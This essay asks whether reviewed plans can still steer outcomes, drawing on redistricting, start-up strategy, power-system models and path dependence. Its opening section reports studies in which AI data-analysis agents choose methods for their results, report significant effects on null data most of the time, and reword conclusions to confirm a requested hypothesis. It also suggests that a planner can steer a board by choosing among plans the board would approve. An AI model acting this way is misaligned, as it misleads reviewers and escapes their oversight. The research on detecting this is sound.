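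The human reviewers often disagreed with each other, and the AI reviewer matched their majority verdict on only 28 of the 40 analyses. Both kinds of reviewer saw only a structured summary of the final method, about as detailed as a published paper. The summary did not mention the agent's other 99 models, so a reviewer could judge whether the method was defensible but not whether the agent had chosen it for its result.

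Because Miao and colleagues recorded every model, they could see how the gap arose. In the first round, agents with opposing personas got nearly identical results. The gap grew as each agent decided what to try next, and grew again when it chose a final model. In one case, two agents found almost the same negative relationship between immigration and welfare support. The agent with an anti-immigration persona took it as evidence for its view. The other suspected that differences between countries were distorting the result and added controls for them. Either response would be reasonable from a human analyst.

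Some choices had predictable effects. Measuring immigration by the number of immigrants already in a country cut the odds of a positive conclusion to about a ninth, while measuring it by the flow of new arrivals made the odds about five times as high. The pro-immigration agents used flows more often than their opponents did. An ordinary reviewer would have no reason to object to either measure, so this is the same kind of choice as a planner for the battery company writing plans around leases instead of sales.

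### How unusual is a reported result?

Miao and colleagues propose a statistic for spotting results that come from the edge of the set of acceptable analyses. A p-value keeps the method fixed and asks how often data with no real effect would give a result at least this extreme. Their m-value, short for multiverse value, keeps the data fixed and varies the method. If T is the result of an acceptable method drawn at random, the m-value of a reported result t is

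m(t) = 2 × min{ P(T ≤ t), P(T ≥ t) }.

If 2% of acceptable methods give a result at least as high as the reported one, m is 0.04. The share is doubled because a result can be extreme in either direction.

To estimate these probabilities for the immigration question, the researchers added a neutral persona and collected every model the agents had tried, more than 6,000. After review, 4,392 remained, and about 71% of those gave a negative estimate. The middle 95% of results had Z-statistics from −5.3 to 2.9, where anything beyond about 2 in either direction counts as significant. The approved analyses therefore included strong evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare and significant evidence that it increases support. In effect size, this range was 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis, so the choice of method created more uncertainty than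 the limited data did. Building the collection cost about $100.

The researchers then calculated m-values for 897 analyses reported by human teams. If the teams had drawn their methods at random from the same collection, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05. The actual share was 13.5% overall and 40% among analyses with significant results. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

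It could also have a more innocent explanation. An m-value depends on which methods are in the collection and how often each occurs, much as Bensinger's claim about random plans depends on the weights. If human experts prefer methods that AI agents rarely try, an ordinary human analysis can look extreme. About 20% of the human analyses used a type of model that the agents had not used. Rebuilding the collection with GPT-5.4 changed few of the classifications, but this is limited reassurance because different language models often behave similarly.

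An m-value for company plans would need even more caution. A board could ask whether a proposed battery plan is unusual among plans from several planners, for example in how much control it gives one firm. An unusual plan might deserve a closer look, but it could also be the most original.

### Newer agents

The effect of the personas may not hold for newer models. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) repeated the immigration experiment with the same prompts. They first rebuilt the data file that Miao and colleagues had distributed, because it assigned some respondents to the wrong country and put some survey answers in the wrong columns. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the original result held on the corrected data. Thirteen of 18 anti-immigration agents found a significant negative effect, and nine of 19 pro-immigration agents found a significant positive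 one. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent with either persona found a significant effect in the direction of its belief.

However, the newer agents still chose analyses based on the results. Gunsilius and colleagues created datasets in which every true effect was zero and asked agents for "one compelling, defensible finding". An analyst who fixed the method in advance would report a significant effect about 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported one 54% of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol 88%, and GPT-6-Luna 98% (97 of 99 datasets).

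They also devised a way to detect this kind of selection without reading the agent's reasoning. An agent first analyses the full data and settles on a method. The researchers then run it again from the beginning on many random subsets of the data, and check how often it settles on the same method when that method gives a favourable result. The selection multiplier is

λ = P(agent chooses the method | its result is favourable) / P(agent chooses the method).

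If λ is 1, the result has no influence on the choice. In one test, GPT-6-Luna analysed the immigration data for an imaginary pro-immigration think tank that wanted a compelling finding. It reported that more immigration goes with lower support for helping the unemployed, the opposite of what such a client might hope for. On the subsets, it chose this method in 79 of 500 runs where the result was favourable and in 32 of 500 where it was not. After allowing for how rare favourable subsets would be if there were no effect, λ was 2.42. Correcting for this influence raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.03, so the finding was weaker but still significant.

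The m-value of the same analysis was 0.23, which is unremarkable. An agent can therefore select a result for its significance even when the result is typical of the analyses it could have reported. The m-value measures where a result lies in the set. The multiplier is more relevant to the planner's influence over outcomes because it measures whether the result influenced the choice, but calculating it requires running the planner hundreds of times under altered conditions.

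The effect also appeared when Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6-Luna the original fast-food restaurant data from a well-known study of New Jersey's minimum wage and asked for the most statistically compelling finding it could justify. The agent could measure employment in several ways and include or omit controls for the restaurant chain. It was between two and nearly 13 times as likely to choose a given option when that option gave the most significant result. A stronger model rated 98.5% of its analyses methodologically sound. Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no such tendency here, although it reported significant effects in 74% of the datasets where none existed.

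In these experiments, many methods were sound, the user had asked for a compelling result, and the agent tended to pick a sound method that produced one. When several plans would pass review, a planner can choose among them to serve another goal. Here, that goal was stated openly in the user's prompt.

Different methods can still produce similar results. Alizadeh and colleagues gave the immigration question 20 times each to Claude Code, running on Opus 4.7, and Codex, running on GPT-5.5. Claude Code fitted 1,058 models and Codex 359, compared with 342 from the 20 human teams in their sample. The methods differed a good deal, but most estimates were close to the human ones. The most common finding was again that an effect of zero could not be ruled out, which was the case for 77% of Claude Code's models and 61% of Codex's. Telling the agents to hold a particular prior view changed some of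 their methods but made no important difference to their estimates or verdicts.

An explicit request to confirm the hypothesis did change Claude Code's verdicts, though it had little effect on Codex. Claude Code's estimates stayed about the same, but it described them differently in its conclusions. This would have misled a reviewer who read only the conclusion, but one with access to the estimates could have caught it. This kind of steering happens in the description of the plan, after the planner has settled everything else.

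### Drawing electoral maps

Most American states have several seats in the House of Representatives and redraw their districts after each census. A map normally has to give every district nearly the same population and keep each district in one piece. Other rules may call for compact shapes, whole counties and a fair chance for minority voters to elect candidates of their choice. Far too many maps meet these criteria to list them all, so researchers take a sample, usually called an ensemble.

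One common method starts with any valid map and changes it a little at a time. The algorithm picks a precinct, a small voting area, on the border between two districts and considers moving it from one to the other. It gives each map a penalty J, which is higher when populations are unequal, shapes are straggling or counties are split. It then accepts the change with probability

min(1, e^(−[J(new) − J(old)])),

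apart from a correction for the number of moves available from each map. Changes that improve the map always go through, and changes that make it worse sometimes do, which keeps the algorithm from getting stuck. After a very large number of steps, researchers keep maps from widely separated points in the run and discard any that miss the criteria. The penalty takes no account of how people vote. Only afterwards do the researchers add up actual votes, precinct by precinct, to see who would have won each district.

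In *Redistricting and the Will of the People* (2014), Jonathan Mattingly of Duke University and Christy Vaughn applied this approach to North Carolina, which then had 13 seats. They sampled maps, favoring those whose districts were compact and equal in population. With the votes cast in 2012, Democrats would have won 7.6 seats on average, and between six and nine under 95% of the maps. They won four under the map the state actually used.

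After a court rejected that map, the legislature adopted a new one in 2016. One of the legislators in charge said openly that it was meant to elect ten Republicans and three Democrats, and it did. Mattingly's group compared it with an ensemble of 24,518 maps whose criteria also included county boundaries and minority representation. Justice Elena Kagan reported the results in her dissent in *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), in which the Supreme Court ruled that federal courts cannot decide claims of partisan gerrymandering. More than 99% of the sampled maps would have elected at least one more Democrat than the enacted map, and more than 70% would have elected two or three more. A map drawn by a bipartisan panel of retired judges was typical of the ensemble.

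The legislature's map was therefore at the far edge of the set. Choosing one of 24,518 maps takes 14.6 bits, but there are 14 possible seat counts, from zero to 13, so the choice could carry at most 3.8 bits about the number of Democrats elected. In practice it carried fewer, since most maps fell within a narrow range. The choice of map was still enough to move several seats in Congress with the same votes.

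The criteria can affect the range of seats, but the two North Carolina ensembles don't isolate the effect of each criterion. A small invented state makes these effects easier to see. It has nine equal precincts in a three-by-three square, and party A wins the four that form a block in the top left corner. The state needs three districts, each made of three precincts connected by shared edges. There are ten possible maps.

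| Criteria | Maps left | A wins two seats | A wins one seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal and connected districts | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Also keep the two A precincts in the top row together | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Instead, make one district entirely from A precincts | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Keeping the two precincts together removes four maps but leaves both outcomes possible. Requiring a district made entirely of A precincts removes six and settles the result, because that district uses three of A's four precincts and leaves A too weak to win another. Rules that concentrate minority voters can have a similar effect in real states if those voters mostly support one party. Such a rule may be justified for other reasons, but whoever writes it also influences how many seats each party wins.

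A reviewer of an ensemble of maps can compare outcomes using a number that everyone understands. A computer can calculate it quickly for thousands of maps, assuming people would vote the same way in new districts. A data analysis also produces its estimate as soon as the code has run. A board rarely has such a number. For the battery company, there is no agreed list of outcomes that matter, and a plan's results depend on how customers, rivals and regulators respond over ten years.

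Data analysis also differs from company planning because two analysts who disagree about immigration are describing the same world. At least one of them is wrong, and better data could eventually settle the question. But two battery plans that lead to different results can both be good, and a company that carries out one usually never sees what the other would have done.

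## Plans for running companies and deploying technologies

In the late 1990s, several American start-ups set out to let people order groceries online for home delivery. Webvan built its own grocery business to replace supermarkets, while Peapod took online orders on their behalf. *Multiple paths to value* (Gans and Stern, 2017) uses the two companies to illustrate that a founder can often turn an idea into a business in several promising ways, but can pursue only one and can't tell beforehand which would do best.

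### Strategies that founders cannot rank

Gans, Stern and Wu (2019), in *Foundations of entrepreneurial strategy*, develop this into a theory of how founders choose. As Gans and Stern had explained two years earlier, the argument has four axioms:

- There is more than one way to make money from a given idea.
- Limited resources prevent a start-up from pursuing more than one of them at a time.
- Founders know too little at the start to rank the alternatives.
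- They can learn more only by partly committing to one path, and this changes the prospects of the others.

In a summary of the theory, David Clough explains that a commitment is a decision that is costly or impossible to reverse and that changes the payoffs of later choices. Founders can discard weak strategies without making a commitment, for example by working out costs, but the theory predicts that several equally attractive strategies will often remain. An experiment that could separate them would also commit the company to some extent. Webvan, for instance, could not easily offer to work with supermarkets after it had set out to displace them.

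Plans that are "equally viable" given what the founders know when they choose can still have very unequal results. Webvan went bankrupt in 2001. Peapod survived and, according to *Strategy for Start-Ups* (Gans, Scott and Stern, 2018), led US online grocery sales for nearly 20 years.

The board of the home-battery company could face the same problem with leases and sales. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each strategy has a 75% chance of being worth $120 million and is otherwise worth $40 million, so each has an expected value of $100 million. The company finds out by trying one for two years. By then it has hired staff and signed contracts to suit that strategy, and the other would be worth only $60 million on average. The company keeps the first strategy if it works and switches if it doesn't. Whichever it tries first, the expected value in millions is

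0.75 × 120 + 0.25 × 60 = 105.

The board therefore has no financial reason to prefer either order. But the company ends up leasing its batteries 75% of the time if it tries leases first, and only 25% of the time if it tries sales first, so a planner that recommends the order can change the odds at no cost to the board. Removing the cost of switching wouldn't change these odds, because a company has no reason to abandon a first strategy that works.

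We can't use the theory to estimate how often boards face such a choice, because it assumes that founders can't rank their alternatives. An established company with years of sales data may be able to rank them quite well. A planner that forecasts better than its board might also identify a clear best option among plans that look equally good to the board.

### Two futures for an emergency-call company

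RapidSOS, a start-up, had developed a way to send a mobile phone's location to the existing American 911 emergency system. Its founders identified four ways to bring the technology to market. They could help equipment suppliers such as Motorola modernise the system, or work with the insurance companies that pay for ambulances. They could also start with people whom the system served badly, such as those with epilepsy, and expand from there. The most ambitious option was to replace the system with an "Uber for ambulances".

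A board could plausibly approve either the plan to work with Motorola or the plan to replace the system. Under the Motorola plan, RapidSOS would be a fairly small engineering company that owns patents and earns licence fees. Public call centres would still decide which ambulance goes where, and the established suppliers would keep their place in the industry.

Under the replacement plan, the company would need far more capital and a network of ambulance operators. If it succeeded, it would control the connection between callers and ambulances, and could influence prices and response times. Local governments might close their own call centres and come to depend on one private firm. Both plans could get ambulances to callers faster and earn investors the same return, but they would lead to different industries, with different organisations responsible for an essential public service.

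Gans and colleagues stress that decisions about customers, technology, competitors and the company's identity depend on each other. This reduces the number of workable plans, as it did with the battery company's 40 decisions, but it also tends to make the remaining plans differ in many respects at once. If RapidSOS chose Motorola as a partner, for example, it would have to make its technology compatible with Motorola's equipment.

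Their framework draws on work with hundreds of start-ups over 20 years, but most of the article's evidence is individual examples. They don't report how many of the start-ups had two or more strategies that an independent board would have approved. They also say that building and controlling a whole new industry structure is out of reach for many ideas, perhaps most. A cautious board might reject the ambulance network for that reason.

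They advise founders to make the final choice based on their own values and motivations. In Smith School of Business' *Solving the Entrepreneurial Paradox*, Gans describes discarding the poor alternatives and then choosing among equally viable ones based on the kind of company the founders want.

### Competition and imitation

These differences may disappear once the companies start competing. Rivals copy whatever sells, and employees take methods with them when they change jobs. Banks and customers may insist on similar terms from every company. If one battery company starts by leasing and another by selling, each might offer both options within a few years.

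Guzman and Li (2020), in *Measuring Founding Strategy*, describe an unresolved dispute over whether a start-up's initial position matters. Some researchers suggest it might not, because the company's future is so uncertain and it has many opportunities to adapt. Others reply that founding choices determine which experiments a company later tries. Guzman and Li point out that the field lacked an empirical answer, partly because nobody had a good way to measure whether one company's position was better than another's.

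Competition can also eliminate a strategy. Shai Agassi spent almost $1 billion on Better Place, which planned to give electric cars swappable batteries. Gans and colleagues consider Tesla's more gradual approach smarter. If the market would have rejected swappable batteries no matter who tried them first, a board's decision to approve Better Place mattered a lot to its investors but had little lasting effect on the car industry.

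How quickly rivals can copy a company depends partly on its plan. A company may use patents to prevent imitation, or it may expect to be copied and rely on speed. Imitation may increase the differences in firms' performance, according to the subtitle of a 2018 paper by Posen and Martignoni. One possible reason is that practices depend on each other, so a rival that copies only some of them may do worse than before.

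Competition can make companies similar without determining what they all end up doing. If every battery firm copies the market leader, they may all use closed software or all use open software, depending on who leads. Similarly, the S-curve is the usual picture of a technology that improves slowly, then quickly, and then levels off, but *Choosing Technology*, by Gans, Kearney and colleagues, treats it as a range of possible outcomes that depends on how much a start-up explores new approaches and how much it exploits what it already has. A model that can compare plans for an entire industry helps show how different they can be.

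### Power systems that cost about the same

Energy researchers use computer models to find the cheapest power system that meets the demand for electricity, given the cost of each technology. A technique called modelling to generate alternatives then looks for very different systems that cost only slightly more.

Neumann and Brown (2019), in *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model*, applied it to Europe. They divided the continent into 100 regions and modelled supply and demand every two hours for a year. The model calculated how much wind, solar, storage and transmission capacity to build in each place. The cheapest fully renewable system cost €246 billion a year. Offshore wind supplied just over half of its electricity, onshore wind 24%, solar 16%, and river hydropower the rest.

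The researchers then turned cost from the goal into a limit. If f(x) is the annual cost of system x and f* is the lowest possible cost, every new system had to satisfy

f(x) ≤ (1 + ε) f*,

where ε is the extra cost they allowed. Within that limit, the computer looked for the system with the least onshore wind, then the one with the most, and did the same for seven other groups of equipment. With eight cost margins and three targets for greenhouse gases, this produced 384 systems. For a fully renewable Europe, small margins made large changes possible:

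| Extra cost a year | What becomes possible |
|---|---|
| 0.5% (€1.2 billion) | About 200 gigawatts more or less onshore wind, or 150 more or less offshore wind |
| 1% (€2.5 billion) | A third less solar capacity |
| 4% (€10 billion) | No onshore wind |
| 7.5% (€18 billion) | No offshore wind |
| 10% (€25 billion) | No solar |

The cheapest system has roughly 750 gigawatts of wind capacity in total, so a change of 200 gigawatts is more than a quarter of it. Within the 10% margin, transmission capacity could be almost twice today's or only slightly above it. Batteries are optional. Once the gas-fired power plants are gone, Europe needs some hydrogen storage and some wind power, which could be all onshore or all offshore.

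There are infinitely many of these systems, because the average of any two that meet demand within the cost limit also meets demand within the limit. For the same reason, any amount of onshore wind between the minimum and the maximum is possible, though not in every combination with other technologies. A system at either extreme uses most of the extra budget, which leaves less room to vary everything else.

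The differences would matter to the people who live with the system, some of whom object to turbines or power lines near their homes. Plans with fewer transmission lines spread electricity production more evenly among the regions. In a less strict scenario, where emissions fell by 95%, any single country could do without any one generation or storage technology and the total cost would rise by no more than 5%, though its neighbours would have to make up for the missing equipment.

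A finance ministry reviewing these plans might well reject one that cost an extra €25 billion a year. Rejecting one for costing 0.5% more than the cheapest plan would be much harder, because nobody can forecast the cost of a future power system accurately enough to know whether the difference is real.

The model covers electricity but not heating or transport, assumes perfect knowledge of the year's weather and demand, and uses one set of prices. It also builds almost everything from scratch, keeping only hydropower and the existing grid. *Broad Ranges of Investment Configurations for Renewable Power Systems* (2021) extends the method to uncertain costs and still finds broad ranges. The paper also fixes one technology at several points within its range, for instance halfway between the least and most solar, and then looks for the least and most of another, which shows more clearly which combinations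 are possible.

The alternatives that reviewers see also depend on how the software searches for them. Most methods solve the model repeatedly with different goals, so they can miss plans that those goals don't lead to. *ORACLE* (2025) instead approximates the entire set of near-optimal designs to a chosen accuracy, and can then sample designs with almost no further computation. In a test on a detailed model of Switzerland's energy system, the older methods missed significant parts of the set, including important decisions. Even a planner who presents every alternative found may therefore leave out options that a board would want.

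Very different designs may not differ in ways that matter to the people affected. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) points out that researchers usually decide how the alternatives should vary without asking those with a stake in the result. A planner could offer ten power systems with very different mixes of wind and solar that all give one company control of the grid.

Real power systems also don't always develop in the cheapest way. *G-ORACLE* (2026) cites work by Trutnevyte that found this in the history of a national electricity system. Neumann and Brown assume that wind turbines last 25 years and transmission lines 40, so a plan could shape a country's electricity supply for decades even if everyone later regrets it.

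### When an early lead grows

In the European model, the price of a solar panel stays the same no matter how many panels the system includes. In practice, manufacturers often find cheaper ways to make a product as they produce more of it. Some products also become more useful when other people have them. *Path Dependence*, an entry in an encyclopedia of economic history, gives the example of railways, which benefit from using the same track gauge as the lines they connect to. These effects, which economists call increasing returns to adoption, can turn a small early lead into a large and lasting one.

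An urn containing one red ball and one white ball shows how this works. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back along with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red again rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and after two reds it is 3/4. Over many draws, the share of red balls settles at a value that can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the first few draws have by far the most influence on that value. Anyone who could choose the colour of the first draw would raise the expected final share of that colour from 1/2 to 2/3.

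*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) studies a similar process in a market with two technologies, A and B. Half of the customers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each technology gets better as more people adopt it. If B gets far enough ahead, every later customer chooses it, even those who naturally prefer A. This is lock-in, a state in which an early choice is impossible or too costly to reverse.

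Suppose that a customer's natural preference is worth as much as a lead of five earlier adopters. Everyone will then choose whichever technology first gets six customers ahead. Until that happens, each new customer is equally likely to add one to A's lead or take one away. It takes 36 customers on average to reach a lead of six, and each technology wins half the time. If A is d customers ahead, its chance of winning is

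P(A wins) = (d + 6) / 12.

A planner who got the first three customers to choose A would therefore raise A's chance of taking over the market from 50% to 75%.

Arthur found that the more efficient technology doesn't necessarily win, that ordinary knowledge of supply and demand can't predict the winner, and that standard taxes and subsidies may not be enough to change the result. Customers who think ahead can strengthen the effect, because they want to adopt what they expect others to adopt. These results depend on the strength of increasing returns. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* also covers constant returns, where customers follow their own preferences and both technologies survive.

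### The light-water reactor

Most of the world's nuclear power stations use ordinary water, which engineers call light water, to cool the reactor and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Other designs use gas, or water made with a heavier form of hydrogen. In the early years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

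Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes the dominance of light-water reactors largely to the US Navy, which adopted light water early to power its submarines and invested heavily in developing it. When a market for civilian reactors appeared, light water had a large head start, and by the time the alternatives were ready, it was hard to displace. Cowan treats this as a case of increasing returns in which a technology considered inferior came to dominate.

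The first American nuclear power station shows how a military decision shaped civilian nuclear power. According to Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design*, the quickest way to build one was for Admiral Hyman Rickover's naval team to adapt a design they already had. They broke ground at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, within months, and the plant was running less than four years later. Shaw, the engineer who led the work, took charge of the government's reactor development in 1964, as commercial firms were extending the Navy's design. Di Nucci (2019) also traces the growth of the civilian industry to know-how from military establishments.

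A later model by Cowan, in which technologies of unknown merit compete, helps explain the head start. Each trial of a technology gives people experience that improves it and reduces their uncertainty about it. A power company choosing between a familiar reactor and an untested one that might be better therefore has good reason to choose the familiar one. If every company does this, nobody finds out whether the other reactor is better.

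That also makes it hard to tell how much harm the Navy's choice did. Engineers gained far more experience with light water than with its rivals, so comparing today's reactors doesn't show how good the others could have become. The evidence that the Navy's choice affected the type of reactor is stronger than the evidence that it made electricity more expensive or less safe. The Navy wanted to power submarines, so this large effect on civilian power could happen without anyone foreseeing it.

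### The keyboard and its critics

The most famous example of path dependence is the QWERTY keyboard. The economist Paul David used it in a 1985 paper, which Liebowitz and Margolis summarise and dispute in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. David claimed that QWERTY was much worse than a later layout by August Dvorak but survived because of a coordination problem. He argued that few people learned Dvorak because the machines were hard to find, and that the machines were hard to find because few people had learned to use them. He also repeated a claim that typists who switched would recover the cost of retraining within ten days of starting.

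Liebowitz and Margolis consider this example highly problematic and cite their detailed 1990 critique. The ten-day figure in particular seems doubtful. An employer with a large typing office could have bought the machines and retrained the staff without waiting for anyone else. If employers could recover the cost in ten days, the rest of the year's gains would have been profit, and it's hard to see why so few made the switch.

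Their broader objection is that economists use "path dependence" for three different situations. In the harmless kind, an early choice has lasting effects, but no alternative would have been better. Their example is someone who starts parting their hair on the left as a child and does so for life. In the regrettable kind, people later discover that another choice would have been better, but nobody could have known this at the time. In the avoidable kind, people knew or could have known about a better, feasible choice and still didn't make it.

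The victory of VHS over Beta, an incompatible video recorder format, could fit any of these descriptions. If the formats were equally good, the result was harmless. If Beta was better for reasons nobody could have anticipated, the result was regrettable. It was avoidable only if buyers had enough information to know that Beta was better and some feasible arrangement would have let them choose it together. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that VHS was not inferior.

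They accept that the harmless and regrettable kinds are common, but say there is no good evidence for the avoidable kind. A large avoidable loss gives people a reason to escape it, for example by coordinating a switch. If coordination would cost more than it gained, in their view the better outcome was never available. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) later concluded that claims of lock-in to inferior outcomes had no empirical support in private markets, but added that less is known about other settings. Light-water reactors are partly in those other settings, since a navy and a government agency made many of the important decisions.

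This is a strong reply to the claim that markets often get stuck with bad technology, but it does little to weaken the argument about steering, which needs only the harmless kind of path dependence. Liebowitz and Margolis themselves say that a theory of efficiency can't predict which of several equally efficient options will win. If two battery standards would serve customers equally well, a planner can choose either without causing economic loss, and the choice may still determine which company controls the standard.

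The distinction between regrettable and avoidable mistakes also depends on who knows what. Suppose a board approves a standard in good faith and regrets it ten years later, but the planner knew from the start that another standard was better. The mistake was regrettable for the board acting alone, but avoidable for the board and planner together, because the planner could have told the board.

### What diverges, and over what period

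Review tends to make approved plans similar in the respects that the reviewer checks. Neumann and Brown required every system to meet demand and cost at most 10% more than the cheapest. Their requirements didn't limit onshore wind, so the amount ranges from none to more than the cheapest system includes. Similarly, if a board checks business plans only for profit by year seven, the plans that pass should look fairly similar on expected profit but may differ widely on ownership, repair or control of data.

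Within about five years, one of the grocery companies went bankrupt while the other survived. This mattered a lot to investors and employees but less to shoppers, who could still buy groceries in other ways. The reactor case spans several decades and involves a clear difference in technology, but the effect on the price and safety of electricity is uncertain. The keyboard layout has lasted for more than a century, but if Liebowitz and Margolis are right, it may have made almost no difference to how fast people type.

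These examples are probably more dramatic than average. Economists wrote about reactors and keyboards because an early choice seemed to have lasted, and they have less reason to write about ones that soon stopped mattering. The energy models don't have this bias, but they compare only simulated systems.

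## Whether the differences last

Two plans for the battery company could have very different results after ten years and almost identical ones after two hundred. A difference may fade as later decisions and accidents offset it. It may grow, as in Arthur's model, where the first few customers can determine which product the whole market adopts. Or lock-in may keep it at whatever size it has reached.

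### How fast a difference fades

The simplest model of fading assumes that a difference loses the same share of its size in every period. If D0 is the difference at the start and h is its half-life in years, the difference after t years is

D(t) = D0 × 2^(−t/h).

If the difference has a half-life of 20 years, about 3% of it is left after 100 years and 0.1% after 200. Nobody knows the half-life for real business plans, so the table compares this case with three others, using invented numbers throughout.

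| Share of the starting difference left after | 20 years | 100 years | 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fades with a half-life of 20 years | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Fades with a half-life of 100 years | 87% | 50% | 25% |
| 5% locked in, the rest fades with a half-life of 20 years | 53% | 8% | 5% |
| Grows by 1% a year | 122% | 270% | 732% |

A small locked part can matter more than everything that fades. In the third row, the 95% that fades totals about 27 years' worth of the starting difference over all future years. The locked 5% overtakes that total after about 550 years. An average half-life for a whole plan can therefore mislead, because the effects of 39 decisions may fade while the effect of one lasts.

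### Accidents and convergence

Some differences stay at full size until an event wipes them out. If such an event has a 50% chance of happening each century, the expected difference follows the same formula with a half-life of 100 years, and after a thousand years it is 0.1% of its original size.

Philosophers call this reasoning the washout argument. They use it mainly against the idea that people should choose actions today for their effects in a billion years. For an action to matter then, each event in a very long chain must depend on the one before, and nobody along the way may reverse the result or cause it in another way. Even if the chain had only a 1% chance of breaking in each million years, its chance of lasting a billion years would be 0.004%.

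This is very persuasive for a billion years and much less so for one or two centuries. It also assumes that the chance of a break stays roughly constant. Suppose instead that the chance is 50% in the first century, 25% in the second, 12.5% in the third, and goes on halving. The chance that the difference survives every century is then

(1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/8) × … ≈ 0.29,

however long one waits. So the argument fails for anything that becomes harder to dislodge the longer it lasts.

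Differences may also fade because separate efforts lead to the same result. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876, so the world would probably have had telephones without either of them. Whichever battery plan the board approves, chemists in many countries will keep looking for cheaper cells, and the company will probably end up buying them from whoever succeeds. Competition also reduces differences when it removes arrangements that cost customers more.

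Convergence of this kind applies to technologies that many people are looking for, and to arrangements whose rivals can do the same job more cheaply. It gives little reason to expect that two equally efficient arrangements will merge, or that competition will favour things people value but customers don't pay for.

### Small acts and the distant future

An opposing argument is that even trivial differences grow. James Lenman's *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) makes this argument with a story, which Shiller retells in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*. In southern Germany around 100 BC, a bandit destroys a village but on a whim spares a pregnant woman called Angie. She is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so Hitler would never have lived if the bandit had killed her.

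Almost any act can have effects of this sort. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves imagines pausing to help an old woman across a road. The delay changes where both people are for the rest of the day, and slightly delays or speeds up the people they meet. Some of those people were going to conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born, who does different things and meets different people. If each changed person leads to two changed people in the next generation, a single change reaches a billion people in 30 generations.

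Philosophers have offered two reasons for ignoring these effects, and Greaves rejects both. G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart suggested that the effects of an act shrink with time, like ripples on a pond. But the number of people whose existence depends on the act goes up. The other suggestion is that the good and bad effects cancel out. If each effect adds or subtracts one unit at random, the expected size of the total after n effects is about

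√(2n/π),

which is 8 after 100 effects and 80 after 10,000. The average effect gets closer to zero, but the total tends to move further away from it.

Any two approved battery plans will therefore almost certainly lead to different people being alive in a century. Choosing a repairable battery changes which houses electricians visit and when, which is enough to change who is later born. The difference between the plans, measured by who exists and which events take place, grows until it affects nearly everyone.

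Greaves points out that for every story in which helping the old woman leads to a murderous dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. These possibilities therefore add nothing to the difference in expected value between the two acts, although the actual difference in value may be enormous. Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, under which people give equal probability to possibilities when they have no evidence to separate them. The principle can produce contradictory probabilities. For a book of unknown colour, it gives red a probability of 1/2 if the options are "red" and "not red", and a much lower one if the options are all the colours. Greaves replies that some restricted version must still be right, since everyone uses one for an ordinary coin.

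Shiller goes further and argues that the effects on the quality of the future dissipate, at least if the laws of nature involve chance and chance events are common. Every act then leaves open an immense number of futures. If each order of a shuffled deck of cards led to a different future, one shuffle would leave open about 10^67 futures. Shiller roughly estimates that there are only 10^31 distinguishable totals of human welfare. The futures left open by two different acts are therefore like two huge random samples from the same population, and they should contain nearly the same proportions of good and bad outcomes. Sparing Angie made Hitler himself possible, but her descendants were no more likely than other people's to include someone like him.

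An example with two coins shows how the effect of a first step disappears. One coin lands heads 98% of the time and the other lands tails 98% of the time. Someone starts with either coin and switches to the other whenever a toss lands on the current coin's less likely side. The hundredth toss matches the starting coin's bias slightly less than 51% of the time. The starting coin's advantage over an even chance shrinks by 4% with each toss, so it halves every 17 tosses.

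But this depends on there always being a chance of switching. If the rules forbid any switch after the tenth toss, the starting coin has an 83% chance of staying in use forever. Shiller accepts that some special acts may have effects that last indefinitely, and claims only that routine ones don't. A ten-year plan for millions of homes may be less routine than crossing a road. And if the world is deterministic, one plan does lead to the better future, though possibly for reasons nobody could know.

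Greaves also describes cases where the possibilities don't mirror each other. Giving people bednets against malaria saves children's lives, which affects the later size of the population. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad, and it is unclear how to weigh them. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness, as opposed to the simple kind in the road example. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes the distinction and concludes that the problem is worse than Greaves thinks. Burch-Brown's *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) gives a more hopeful reply to Lenman, arguing that people can know that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if they can't trace the consequences of a single act.

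Closed battery software looks like a case of complex cluelessness. One operator in charge of every battery could respond quickly to a blackout, but could also raise prices, and an attack on its systems would affect every home at once. These effects arise through different mechanisms, so a board can't assume that they cancel out. The software decision also affects who is born, but that gives the board no reason to prefer either option.

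### Differences that lasted for centuries

Economic historians have looked for early differences that still affect people today. Under a system called the mita, Spanish rulers made indigenous communities in parts of what are now Peru and Bolivia send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines from 1573 to 1812. Melissa Dell's *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010) compares districts on either side of the mita's boundary. Almost 200 years after the system ended, household consumption was about 25% lower in the districts that had supplied workers, and stunted growth among children was about six percentage points more common.

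A gap with a half-life of 20 years would have shrunk by a factor of several hundred in that time, so something must have sustained the 25% gap. Dell attributes it to land ownership and public services. Districts inside the boundary had fewer large landowners and less education, and today they have poorer connections to the road network. In this account, the institutions that forced labour had shaped kept producing differences after it ended.

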